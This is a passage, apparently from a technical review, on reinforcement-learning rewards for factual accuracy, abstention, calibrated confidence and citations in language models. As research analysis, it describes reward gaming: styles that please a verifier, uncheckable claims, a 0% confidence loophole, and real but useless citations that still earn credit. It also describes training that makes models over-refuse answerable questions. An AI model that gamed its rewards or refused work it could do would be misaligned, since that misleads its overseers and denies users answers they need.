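Binary RAR removed false claims without removing many true ones. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Other skills held up, partly because the researchers stopped training if any test score fell by more than 10%.

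The comparison with VeriScore is less conclusive than it appears in the table. Tong Chen and colleagues describe no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, and Meta's runs without that term also lost helpfulness. The result is therefore evidence against rewarding supported claims alone, which Meta had already found inadequate, but it doesn't test Meta's full reward. Chen's team has other evidence for an all-or-nothing score. When the same verifier rated answers from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly. When the team converted VeriScore to pass or fail, style still affected the reward, which suggests that judging the answer as a whole also matters.

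Binary RAR also lets through claims that the evidence doesn't address. Of the 320 claims that people judged for VeriScore, a reward for support would credit 176, while a rule against contradiction would accept 311. The shares would differ with other pages, but the rule against contradiction would still accept more claims. An invented detail passes whenever the saved pages don't mention it, and a true claim fails if a page wrongly contradicts it. In theory, a model could fill its answers with claims that nobody can check. Qwen3 8B apparently didn't, since Binary RAR did best on the final test, which counted claims as correct only if evidence supported them.

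In a later comparison, *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains. They trained four models with each of the two rewards and scored them with VeriScore's $F_1$ measure. Llama 3.1 8B improved by more than 6 points with either reward and Qwen3 14B by 1 to 2 points, but Qwen3 4B and 8B hardly changed or got slightly worse. The measure alone doesn't explain the disagreement. $F_1$ is a harder test than precision because it also counts the number of supported claims, but a model that drops false claims and keeps the true ones should still score higher on it.

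Luo and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had less reason to tune the others. Their method uses VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then trains the model to label the steps itself and build its answer from the reliable ones. It raised the scores of the same four models by 5 to 10 points.

### Moving the search to before training

Searching the web for every answer is slow, and the search results can change during training. In a Baidu study, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did all the searching before training. For each training question, they had the original model write eight answers, then split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, became a checklist for that question. They also used the supported and refuted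 claims to train a small truthfulness model, which estimates how likely a claim is to be true from its wording alone.

During training, software marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With $C$, $X$ and $M$ as the three counts, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C+X+M}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{C}{C+X}$$

A third reward, $R_{\text{truth}}$, is the truthfulness model's average score over all the claims in the answer, including claims not on the checklist. If an answer gets 6 of 10 checklist items right, contradicts 1 and leaves out 3, its recall is 0.60 and its precision is 0.86. If its average truthfulness is 0.80, and the weights are 1/4 for recall, 1/4 for precision and 1/2 for truthfulness, the total is 0.76. Small additional terms cover general quality, format and excessive length.

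Li and colleagues tried several sets of weights on Qwen2.5 14B. The recall column comes from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. The win rate against the original model comes from LongFact, a set of questions on many subjects.

| Weights (recall, precision, truth) | FActScore | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 0.66 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.68 | 95.0% |
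| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.68 | 94.6% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.37 | 36.8% |

The model became accurate but unhelpful when trained on the truthfulness reward alone, and the checklist alone made it helpful but hardly more accurate. Combining the two produced much fuller answers with some loss of precision. The win rates above 90% are less impressive than they look because the opponent was a pretrained model with only ten examples to guide it. When Li and colleagues started from a model that already had some later training, rewarding FActScore directly gave a slightly higher FActScore than their method (57.6% against 55.7%). But on LongFact, the model trained on FActScore beat its starting point only 29.6% of the time, compared with 79.3% for theirs.

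The method is also fast. With the work running in parallel, its reward took about 2 seconds per answer and needed no searches. FActScore and VeriScore each took nearly 11 seconds and needed 52 and 33 searches, respectively. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took 20 hours, but both can be reused for many training runs.

A checklist can also penalise a particular omission, which a count of supported claims can't do. Suppose a user asks about St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood. The answer says that shops sell it without a prescription and that it helped people with mild depression in some trials. Both claims are true, so the answer has perfect precision and passes Binary RAR. But it leaves out that the herb can make the contraceptive pill less effective, which some readers need to know. If the checklist contains that fact, the omission lowers the answer's recall.

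The checklist will contain it only if it appeared in at least one of the original model's eight answers, Wikipedia supported it, and the filter didn't remove it as unimportant. Even then, it counts as one item among many. The method is designed to teach a model to express what it has already learned, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may also reinforce the original model's mistakes. Checking against Wikipedia should remove many of these, but the truthfulness model receives no evidence during training, so it could give a high score to a false claim that resembles true ones.

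### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding only a correct final answer. This has worked well for mathematics but less well for factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had factual precision about 10 points lower than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

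Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, later published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, read 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not. They traced most of R1's errors to false steps in the reasoning. To reduce such errors, they score each sentence of the reasoning against passages from Wikipedia. A sentence gets +1 if the passages support it, 0 if they neither support nor contradict it, and −1 if they contradict it. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

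The sentence scores also change how training treats each part of an answer. Suppose a model is asked where a film's director was born. Its first sentence names the right director, but its second gives the wrong birthplace, so the answer as a whole earns a negative advantage. Ordinary training would make both sentences less likely. Li and Ng reverse the sign for the supported sentence, so training encourages it and discourages only the false one. They also reverse the sign for a contradicted sentence in an otherwise successful answer, so training discourages that sentence.

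Qwen2.5 7B was trained on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval, accuracy rose from 48% to 83%, but the model picks the correct answer out of two, so this test doesn't measure how often it makes things up. Mathematics scores also rose sharply, as expected when most of the training data was mathematics. Doubling or quadrupling the number of factual questions didn't improve HaluEval accuracy further, and quadrupling it seemed to lower mathematics scores.

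A true sentence that contributes nothing to the answer still earns +1, which could encourage padding. Li and Ng saw no sign of this, since the responses were about as long as those from ordinary training. Their method depends on having the right passages for every question. They used datasets that supply these passages, but most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with any.

*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) scores each sentence by how often its subject and object occur near each other in Wikipedia, which avoids the need for passages. A small model picks out the subject and object, and an index provides the count. A sentence gets −0.2 for no co-occurrences, −0.1 for 1 to 4, 0 for 5 to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more. A separate reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known correct one.

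This is crude because the count ignores what the sentence says about the pair. The false sentence "Marie Curie was born in Paris" would probably get +0.1, since her name and the city must appear together often, while a true sentence about an obscure chemist could get −0.2. But when the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more.

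Combining the rewards worked better than using either alone. On five sets of factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B answered 30.3% correctly before training, about 32.5% after training with either the word counts or the correct-answer reward, and 37.7% with both. Fan and colleagues also ran Li and Ng's method on four models, and their own method had higher average accuracy on all four, by 1 to 4 points. On two Qwen3 models, their training took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with just over 10 hours for Li and Ng's method.

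Although more answers were correct, the reasoning became only slightly more accurate. On a version of FActScore, the precision of Llama 3.2 3B's reasoning rose from 83.7% to 85.0%. Answer accuracy also improved unevenly on PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones. It rose by an average of 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and by 5 to 8 points for the others. The reward is based on how often Wikipedia mentions two things together, so it may help most with the subjects Wikipedia covers most.

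## Rewards that decide when a model should say it does not know

"I don't know" contains no claim to check, so developers have to choose how to score it. Binary RAR gives 1 to any answer that the evidence doesn't contradict, so "I don't know" gets the same score as a perfect answer. Most question-answering tests score it the same as an error. The score for "I don't know" determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

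### The threshold implied by a scoring scheme

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores $a$ and an error scores $-k$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p)k$ on average. Answering therefore beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)k > a, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{a+k}{1+k}$$

The table shows three schemes. Its last column gives the average score for answering when the model has a 50% chance of being right.

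| Score for abstaining ($a$) | Penalty for an error ($k$) | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Average score for answering at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 75% | −1 |

If errors carry no penalty and abstaining earns no credit, even a guess with a one in a thousand chance of being right raises the expected reward. Different schemes can set the same confidence threshold for answering. If a correct answer earns 1, giving 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error sets the same threshold as giving 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error.

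The reward makes abstaining more likely on questions where the model's answers tend to score worse than an abstention, but it doesn't measure $p$. The model can apply the threshold to new questions only if it can tell what it probably knows from what it probably doesn't.

### What a small reward for refusing achieved

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used the 10% scheme. For short questions, they gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for an error and −0.2 for a response in the wrong format. They trained two small models, MiMo 7B and Qwen3 4B, on trivia and mathematics, and made a quarter of the mathematics problems unanswerable. The training also included long answers, which earned full marks for accuracy only if the evidence supported every claim.

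The table shows the results on two sets of factual questions. The remaining responses were mostly refusals.

| Model and test | Correct before | Wrong before | Correct after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, TriviaQA | 36.5% | 61.5% | 45.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 33.7% | 65.9% | 45.4% | 28.9% |
| MiMo, SimpleQA | 1.9% | 51.1% | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3, SimpleQA | 2.7% | 70.6% | 1.8% | 13.0% |

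Errors fell sharply on SimpleQA because these models can answer so few of its questions correctly that even a 10% threshold rules out most attempts. When the trained models did answer, they were right only 12% to 13% of the time. That accuracy is terrible for a reader, but it is just above the threshold, so this reward still favored answering.

The models learned to refuse much faster than they learned to answer correctly. On TriviaQA, MiMo's error rate fell steeply in the first 40 training steps while its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy rose clearly only after the error rate had levelled off.

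The refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues included the instruction to answer unanswerable questions with "I don't know" in only half of the training prompts. When they left it out of the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. Perhaps the model refused so rarely without the instruction during training that there was nothing to reinforce. The researchers advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt.

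### The argument against ordinary grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains such errors in two steps.

A model can learn spelling from patterns in its pretraining data, but it can't use patterns to work out arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday. Under some simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

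Later training could teach the model to admit these gaps, but developers judge models by benchmarks, and most benchmarks award no points for admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Web search doesn't remove the problem, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

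Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. Ordinary grading, which counts only correct answers, puts the guesser ahead by 64 to 60. If the grading also subtracted a point for each error, the guesser would score 28 and the abstaining model would still score 60.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. An instruction might ask the model to answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and explain that a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. For any threshold $t$, the matching penalty is $t/(1-t)$. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is told the penalty can do best under every penalty by adjusting when it answers. Without that information, a cautious model will do better under some penalties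 and a bold one under others.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version published in Nature, tested how the proposal would affect a developer's choices. Each of four leading models from late 2025 answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed, a simple method for reducing errors. Under ordinary grading on SimpleQA, this method lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for instance, fell from 71% to 61%. When the question stated that abstaining would earn half a point, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for errors, the method improved every model's score. On the penalty scale, Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

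The method also improved scores when the question stated that there was no penalty, but the researchers had changed the method for this case. When the model's answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining.

One objection to stating a threshold in the question is that models may not act on it. In the Nature experiment, models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the error-reducing method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes frontier models as effectively "penalty-blind" when prompts state the penalty. The two studies disagree on how much models respond, but both suggest that stating the penalty isn't enough.

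Kalai and colleagues raise other objections themselves. Users rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves little room for a partial answer, such as "the birthday is in autumn".

Their explanation of why models still guess after training is also mostly an argument about incentives. They show which models and methods a benchmark would favour, but not that changing benchmarks has led any developer to train differently. Training experiments give more direct evidence that rewarding only correct answers stops models from saying they don't know.

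### Separating errors from abstentions

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be correct. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-way reward that gave −1 for both abstentions and errors, so guessing never scored lower than abstaining.

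The training used GRPO. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, of which one is right, two are wrong and one is an abstention. The three-way reward gives them 1, −1, −1 and 0, which average −0.25. The abstention's reward is above that average, so the abstention becomes more likely. If two answers are right and only one is wrong, the average is +0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely. Under the two-way reward, an abstention never does better than an error.

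The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The model answered either from memory or with retrieved documents. R-Tuning, an older method, trains the model by imitation to say "I don't know" to training questions that it got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Training | Memory: correct | Memory: wrong | Memory: abstained | Documents: correct | Documents: wrong | Documents: abstained |
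|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-way reward raised accuracy and eliminated abstention, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. With documents, the three-way reward produced about 8 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the two-way reward, but also about 29 fewer errors.

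Without documents, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained about as often as the one trained with R-Tuning, but it gave many more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. It must therefore have been better at choosing when to abstain. One likely reason is that its training kept testing what the model knew as it changed, while R-Tuning fixed its list of unknown questions in advance.

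*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for abstaining from question to question based on the model's sampled answers, on the theory that a model whose answers conflict probably doesn't know. This did not lower accuracy, but it beat a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, so the simpler reward remains a strong competitor.

### When a model refuses too much

OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of its research, that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a model that always abstained would be useless, and training can push a model far in that direction.

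MuSiQue, one of Wei and colleagues' test sets, has questions that require combining several facts. Without documents, Qwen2.5 7B originally got 7.9% of them right and 76.7% wrong. After training with the three-way reward, it got 3.6% right and 5.3% wrong, and abstained on the other 91%. It lost more than half of its correct answers but avoided about 17 errors for each one it lost, which is an excellent trade under a 50% threshold. However, someone who wanted a lead to follow up might have preferred the guesses.

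Over-refusal can also be hard to undo. If the model refuses in every sample for a question, all the samples get the same reward and every advantage is zero. The reward then doesn't encourage the model to try answering, even if it could now answer correctly.

Some accuracy scores rise when a model refuses more questions. Wang and colleagues counted a long answer as accurate only if all its claims were correct, and counted a refusal as accurate because it made no claims. On biographies, Qwen3 4B's score rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. Human readers found that the model refused about 30% of the questions, so refusals could account for roughly three-quarters of the gain.

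Refusing a whole question loses more useful information when the answer would have been long, because the model may know most of it. Luo and colleagues compared their method, calibration-aware generation, with training that teaches a model to abstain. On long answers, abstention training cut Qwen3 8B's average $F_1$ score from 65.6 to 30.2 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 61.5 to 24.2. A large drop is likely on this measure because a refusal has no supported claims and so scores zero, but the reader also loses whatever the model could have said correctly.

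Calibration-aware generation instead keeps the parts of an answer that came from reliable reasoning steps. To make the training examples, Luo and colleagues measured the share of each step's claims that passed VeriScore, and used GPT-5 to remove or soften anything in the answer that came from a step below a set minimum. In a check of 1,000 answers, this rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 classified 96% of the rewritten answers as adding nothing new.

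The model learns by imitating these examples, and smaller models then also learn from a stronger model's word-by-word predictions. This part of the training uses no reward, so the developer does not have to put a value on refusing, but still has to choose how many unsupported claims make a step unreliable.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer and state how sure it is. To train this, developers need a reward that is highest, on average, when the model states its actual confidence. A simple penalty for the distance between the stated confidence and the truth doesn't do this.

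Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and states a confidence of $q$. The outcome $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One possible penalty is the distance between $q$ and $c$, and another is the square of that distance, known as the Brier score. The table shows the average of each penalty.

| Stated confidence | Average distance | Average squared distance (Brier score) |
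|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The model scores best under the plain distance by reporting 100% confidence, but under the squared distance by reporting 60%, its true chance of being right. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the true chance scores best, whatever that chance is.

By itself, the Brier score has a loophole. A model could give an answer that it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and pay no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by also rewarding correctness:

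$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

An honest model that is right with probability $p$ now earns $p^2$ on average, or 0.36 in the example, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its true chance of being right. The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, does not work here because the honest answer would earn about −0.07, less than the deliberately wrong one.

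The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. They measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. An ordinary correctness reward gave 63.0% accuracy and a gap of 0.37, while the new reward gave 62.1% accuracy and a gap of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.21 with the new reward.

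A model that gets 62% of questions right can have no gap between confidence and accuracy by stating 62% every time, without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, this happened 69% of the time with the new reward, against 50% (no better than chance) for the model trained for correctness alone. With this improvement, a reader who relied on the model's stated confidence would still accept many errors.

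### Letting the user set the risk

If a model states its confidence in each answer, each user can choose the minimum confidence an answer needs to be shown. Someone settling a bet could set it at 30%, while someone checking a medicine could set it at 95%.

The reward from Damani and colleagues suits this use better than it may seem. Suppose abstaining earns $t$, a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns 0, so that the threshold is $t$. If $t$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever $q$ is above $t$, its average score is

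$$\int_0^q c\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = qc + \frac{1-q^2}{2}$$

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives $2qc - q^2$, which equals $c-(q-c)^2$. Training with this reward therefore amounts to training for every threshold at once. But separate software has to compare the confidence with the user's threshold and hide answers whose confidence is below it.

Training a model to adjust its own refusals to a stated threshold has been harder. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers chose a random threshold for answering each training question, stated it in the prompt with the scoring rules, and rewarded the model accordingly. The model made fewer errors overall, but it refused about as often whatever the threshold was. The researchers think the constantly changing threshold made the reward too noisy for the model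 to learn a consistent strategy.

*Honesty over Accuracy* describes the workaround of training a separate model for each error penalty. These specialized models currently outperform a single model meant to adjust to the penalty. A developer can also combine them by passing a question to another model whenever one abstains, though this requires extra queries.

The newest attempt, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), introduces RLEC, which trains one model to follow the confidence target in the prompt, without separate software. The paper appeared in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it.

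If such training works reliably, users could tell a model how sure it must be before it answers, but they would not control what it bases its confidence on. A model that is 95% sure of a claim would pass the same threshold whether its confidence came from a forum thread or a review of clinical trials.

Developers could also set the threshold by subject. A penalty of 9 for errors about medicines would require 90% confidence, while a penalty of 0.25 for errors about films would require only 20%. Wang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues used the same scores for every subject, so a wrong drug dose received the same penalty as a wrong release date. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect the harm an error could do, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They prefer to state a threshold openly, even if it is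 somewhat arbitrary.

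## Rewards for citations that support their claims

A fact check compares a claim with whatever evidence the software can find, but a reader who wants to verify an answer usually starts with the page it cites. If that page is irrelevant, the reader has to do the research again, even when the claim is true. Several groups have therefore trained models with a reward for citing pages that support their claims. Citations improved sharply in these experiments, although other rewards may have contributed.

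### Citation precision and recall

The usual measures of citation quality come from ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Tianyu Gao and colleagues for models that write answers with citations. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A citation fails if its sentence isn't fully supported. It also fails if it can't support the sentence on its own and the sentence's other citations are enough without it.

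Suppose a model writes that vitamin C shortens colds slightly but does not prevent them. It cites a trial on the length of colds, a trial on prevention, and a health ministry's page listing daily amounts. Together the three sources support the sentence, so its recall is 1. Removing either trial would leave half of the sentence unsupported, but removing the ministry's page would change nothing. Two of the three citations contribute, so precision is 2/3.

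A model can raise citation recall by citing every available page, which lowers precision, or raise precision by citing only when a source clearly supports the claim, which lowers recall. Researchers therefore often combine the two measures in an $F_1$ score, as they do with factual precision and recall.

Chengyu Huang and colleagues turned these measures into rewards in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024). They attached a recall reward to each sentence and a precision reward to each citation, so that training could discourage a bad citation without discouraging the text around it. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with these rewards and another for correct answers did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

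### From a working link to a source the model used

A cited page may not exist, may be about something else, or may cover the right subject without supporting the sentence that cites it. It may also support the sentence even though the model never relied on it. Each of these failures needs a different check, and the checks get harder in roughly that order.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a citation that doesn't support its claim. A sentence describes a Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and links to a calculus textbook. The link works and the textbook covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums. In a test report that the researchers built with deliberate errors, 98.4% of the links worked and 79.3% led to a relevant page, but only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. A reward based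 only on whether links work would have approved almost all of these citations.

More searching does not solve the problem. Leung and colleagues cite their group's earlier study of 14 models, in which the accuracy of factual support fell by about 42% as tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

To test whether a model relied on a source, researchers can take the source away. SelfCite, a method that Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues published in 2025, measures how probable the model finds its own sentence $s$ with different parts of the retrieved text in front of it. The reward is

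$$\log p(s \mid \text{cited text only}) - \log p(s \mid \text{everything except the cited text})$$

The reward is the log of the sentence's probability given only the cited text, divided by its probability given everything else. If those probabilities are 0.16 and 0.02, the reward is log 8, or about 2.1. Chuang and colleagues used this score to choose among candidate citations and to build preference pairs for training, which raised citation $F_1$ by up to 5.3 points. The method needs no human labels or separate judge.

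But a good citation can also get a low score. If the model learned the fact in pretraining, or if another passage contains the same information, removing the cited text hardly changes the probability. The citation would then get almost no reward, even if it is what a reader needs.

Other systems find citations after writing the answer. RARR (2023) searches for evidence on a finished text and edits the statements that disagree with what it finds. ALCE also tested a simpler version, in which a model answers from memory and software attaches the best-matching passage. These citations were much worse than those of models that had read the passages first. When such a citation does support its sentence, it is as useful as any other for checking the fact, but it doesn't explain why the model made the claim.

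### DR Tulu's citation reward

DR Tulu, an open 8-billion-parameter model, has the most fully documented citation reward. It is built for "deep research", in which a model searches repeatedly and then writes a long report. Shao, Asai and colleagues (*DR Tulu*, 2026) first trained Qwen3 8B to imitate about 16,000 examples of searching and writing, many of them produced by GPT-5, and then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. Each citation in DR Tulu's reports gives the identifier of a snippet, a passage that one of the model's searches returned.

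To compute the reward, software first splits the report into claims. An LLM judge then gives each claim $c$ two scores:

- Recall, $r(c)$, is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. For a claim with no citation, it is 0 if the judge thinks the claim needs one and 1 if not.
- Precision, $p(c)$, is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. For a claim with no citation it is always 1.

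The two scores combine into an $F_1$ for each claim, $2rp/(r+p)$, which is 0 if both are 0. The full reward is

$$0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,V$$

where $\overline{F_1}$ is the average over all claims and $V$ is the share of the cited identifiers that match a snippet the model really retrieved. If the report cites nothing, $V$ is 0. The table works out the reward for some simple cases.

| Report | Average $F_1$ | $V$ | Reward |
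|---|---|---|---|
| Citations fully support every claim | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Citations partly support every claim | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 |
| All citations are real, but none supports its claim | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| No citations, though every claim needs one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No citations, and no claim needs one | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

A report whose citations support nothing therefore earns 0.4, while the same report without citations earns 0. This difference makes some sense early in training, when the model is still learning to copy identifiers correctly. But $V$ counts only the identifiers that appear, so a report with a single identifier earns the full 0.4 if that identifier is real, no matter how many other claims lack a citation.

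The precision score also fails to penalise useless citations, because it treats all the snippets cited for a claim as one text. In the earlier example, the two trials and the ministry's page together are clearly relevant, so the claim gets full marks. ALCE's precision score would have penalised the useless citation. If the snippets are irrelevant, they can't support the claim either, so recall is already 0. Provided that the judge is consistent, the only effect of the precision score is to raise the credit for partial support from 0.5 to 0.67.

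The invented answer about vitamin C from the start of this reference would receive a reward of about 0.73. The forum thread fully supports its claim, the ministry's page doesn't support its claim at all, and the review partly supports an overstated claim. The average $F_1$ is therefore 0.56, and all three links are real. Deleting the ministry's link would leave the reward unchanged, because the claim would still score 0 for lacking a citation. The reward also does not penalize citing a runners' forum for a medical claim.

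Shao and colleagues combine this reward with three others. For the main one, a judge scores the report on each criterion in a rubric, a list of what makes a good answer to that particular question. A language model writes the first criteria from documents it has searched for, then adds new ones during training by comparing the policy's own reports. Some of the new criteria penalise bad habits. A report full of real but useless citations gains little from the rubric unless its content is good, and it also misses the 0.6 for support. The two smaller rewards do less to discourage such citations. One rewards up to three searches, and the other rewards correct formatting, including at least one citation of any quality.

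### How much the citation reward contributed

The table shows citation precision and recall on ScholarQA-CS2, a test of 100 questions about scientific literature. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the test, while GPT-4.1 mini was the judge during training, so the gain doesn't come only from learning what scores highly with one judge.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 65.3 | 51.6 |
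| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5 with search | 67.8 | 45.6 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA (Claude Sonnet) | 92.4 | 81.2 |

DR Tulu's advantage over OpenAI's systems comes partly from the format of its citations. It cited short snippets, while the OpenAI systems gave only web addresses, so the researchers had to download the pages and use their text as evidence. Ai2 ScholarQA, which did best, follows a fixed procedure built for literature questions.

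The training gain is large, but the researchers' experiment casts doubt on whether the citation reward caused it. After 650 training steps, they split the run in two, kept the citation reward in one branch and removed it from the other, and continued both to step 1,300. The branch without the reward scored slightly higher on average across four tests (61.2 against 60.6) and on ScholarQA-CS2 (86.7 against 86.4). The ScholarQA-CS2 score averages four measures, including citation precision and recall, so citation quality can't have fallen far unless the other two measures rose to offset it.

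But both branches had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have learned to cite well without it. In the main run, Shao and colleagues switched the reward off at step 650 because it had levelled off and was slowing training down. Citation performance later dropped, and they switched the reward back on from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000.

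*DEEPRUBRIC*, a paper by another group (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports DR Tulu's scores at intermediate training steps. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, with the citation reward off, the model's citation recall fell from 76.1 to 73.7 and its precision from 90.6 to 88.6, while the share of rubric criteria it met rose from 84.8% to 89.6%. The finished model had regained its precision but not its recall. The evaluation used only 100 questions, so differences of two or three points could be noise. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the rubric encouraged the model to say more and nothing encouraged it to cite what it added.

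### The same weights in DeepRubric

Zhu and colleagues trained their model, DeepRubric, also from Qwen3 8B and kept DR Tulu's weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but they changed the component weighted 0.4. It still depends on the share of identifiers that resolve, but now also on whether the cited spans are long enough to be meaningful, whether the citations are spread evenly through the report, and whether there are at least six different ones. A report with a single useless citation now gets about 0.3 instead of 0.4, and would need several spread through the text to get the full 0.4.

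The paper weights the rubric at 0.5, format at 0.2, citations at 0.2 and searching at 0.1 in the whole reward. Well-spread citations that support nothing would therefore add up to 0.08 through the citation reward and 0.04 through the format reward. That total of 0.12 is more than the model gets for fully meeting one rubric criterion, which adds about 0.07 on an average question with seven criteria. Citations that support their claims add 0.24, so the model still has a reason to improve them.

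With reinforcement learning, DeepRubric's citation precision rose from 83.9 to 91.5 and its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2. It needed about 750 GPU hours. The version of DR Tulu that Zhu and colleagues compared it with used 9,700 GPU hours and had nearly the same average score as DeepRubric on three tests.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this efficiency to their rubrics. Other developers usually start with a question and ask a model what a good answer should contain. Zhu and colleagues start with documents, break a topic into progressively narrower questions that the documents can answer, and use these to write the final question and its criteria. To test the criteria directly, they took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible false ones. The original scored higher than the altered version in 93.9% of pairs under their rubrics, against 86.8% under rubrics written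 from the question and passages retrieved with it. A rubric can therefore catch some false statements without a separate citation reward, which may help explain why DR Tulu did so well without one. Zhu and colleagues did not train a version without the citation reward, so their results don't show how much it adds.

### Evidence that has to connect to the answer

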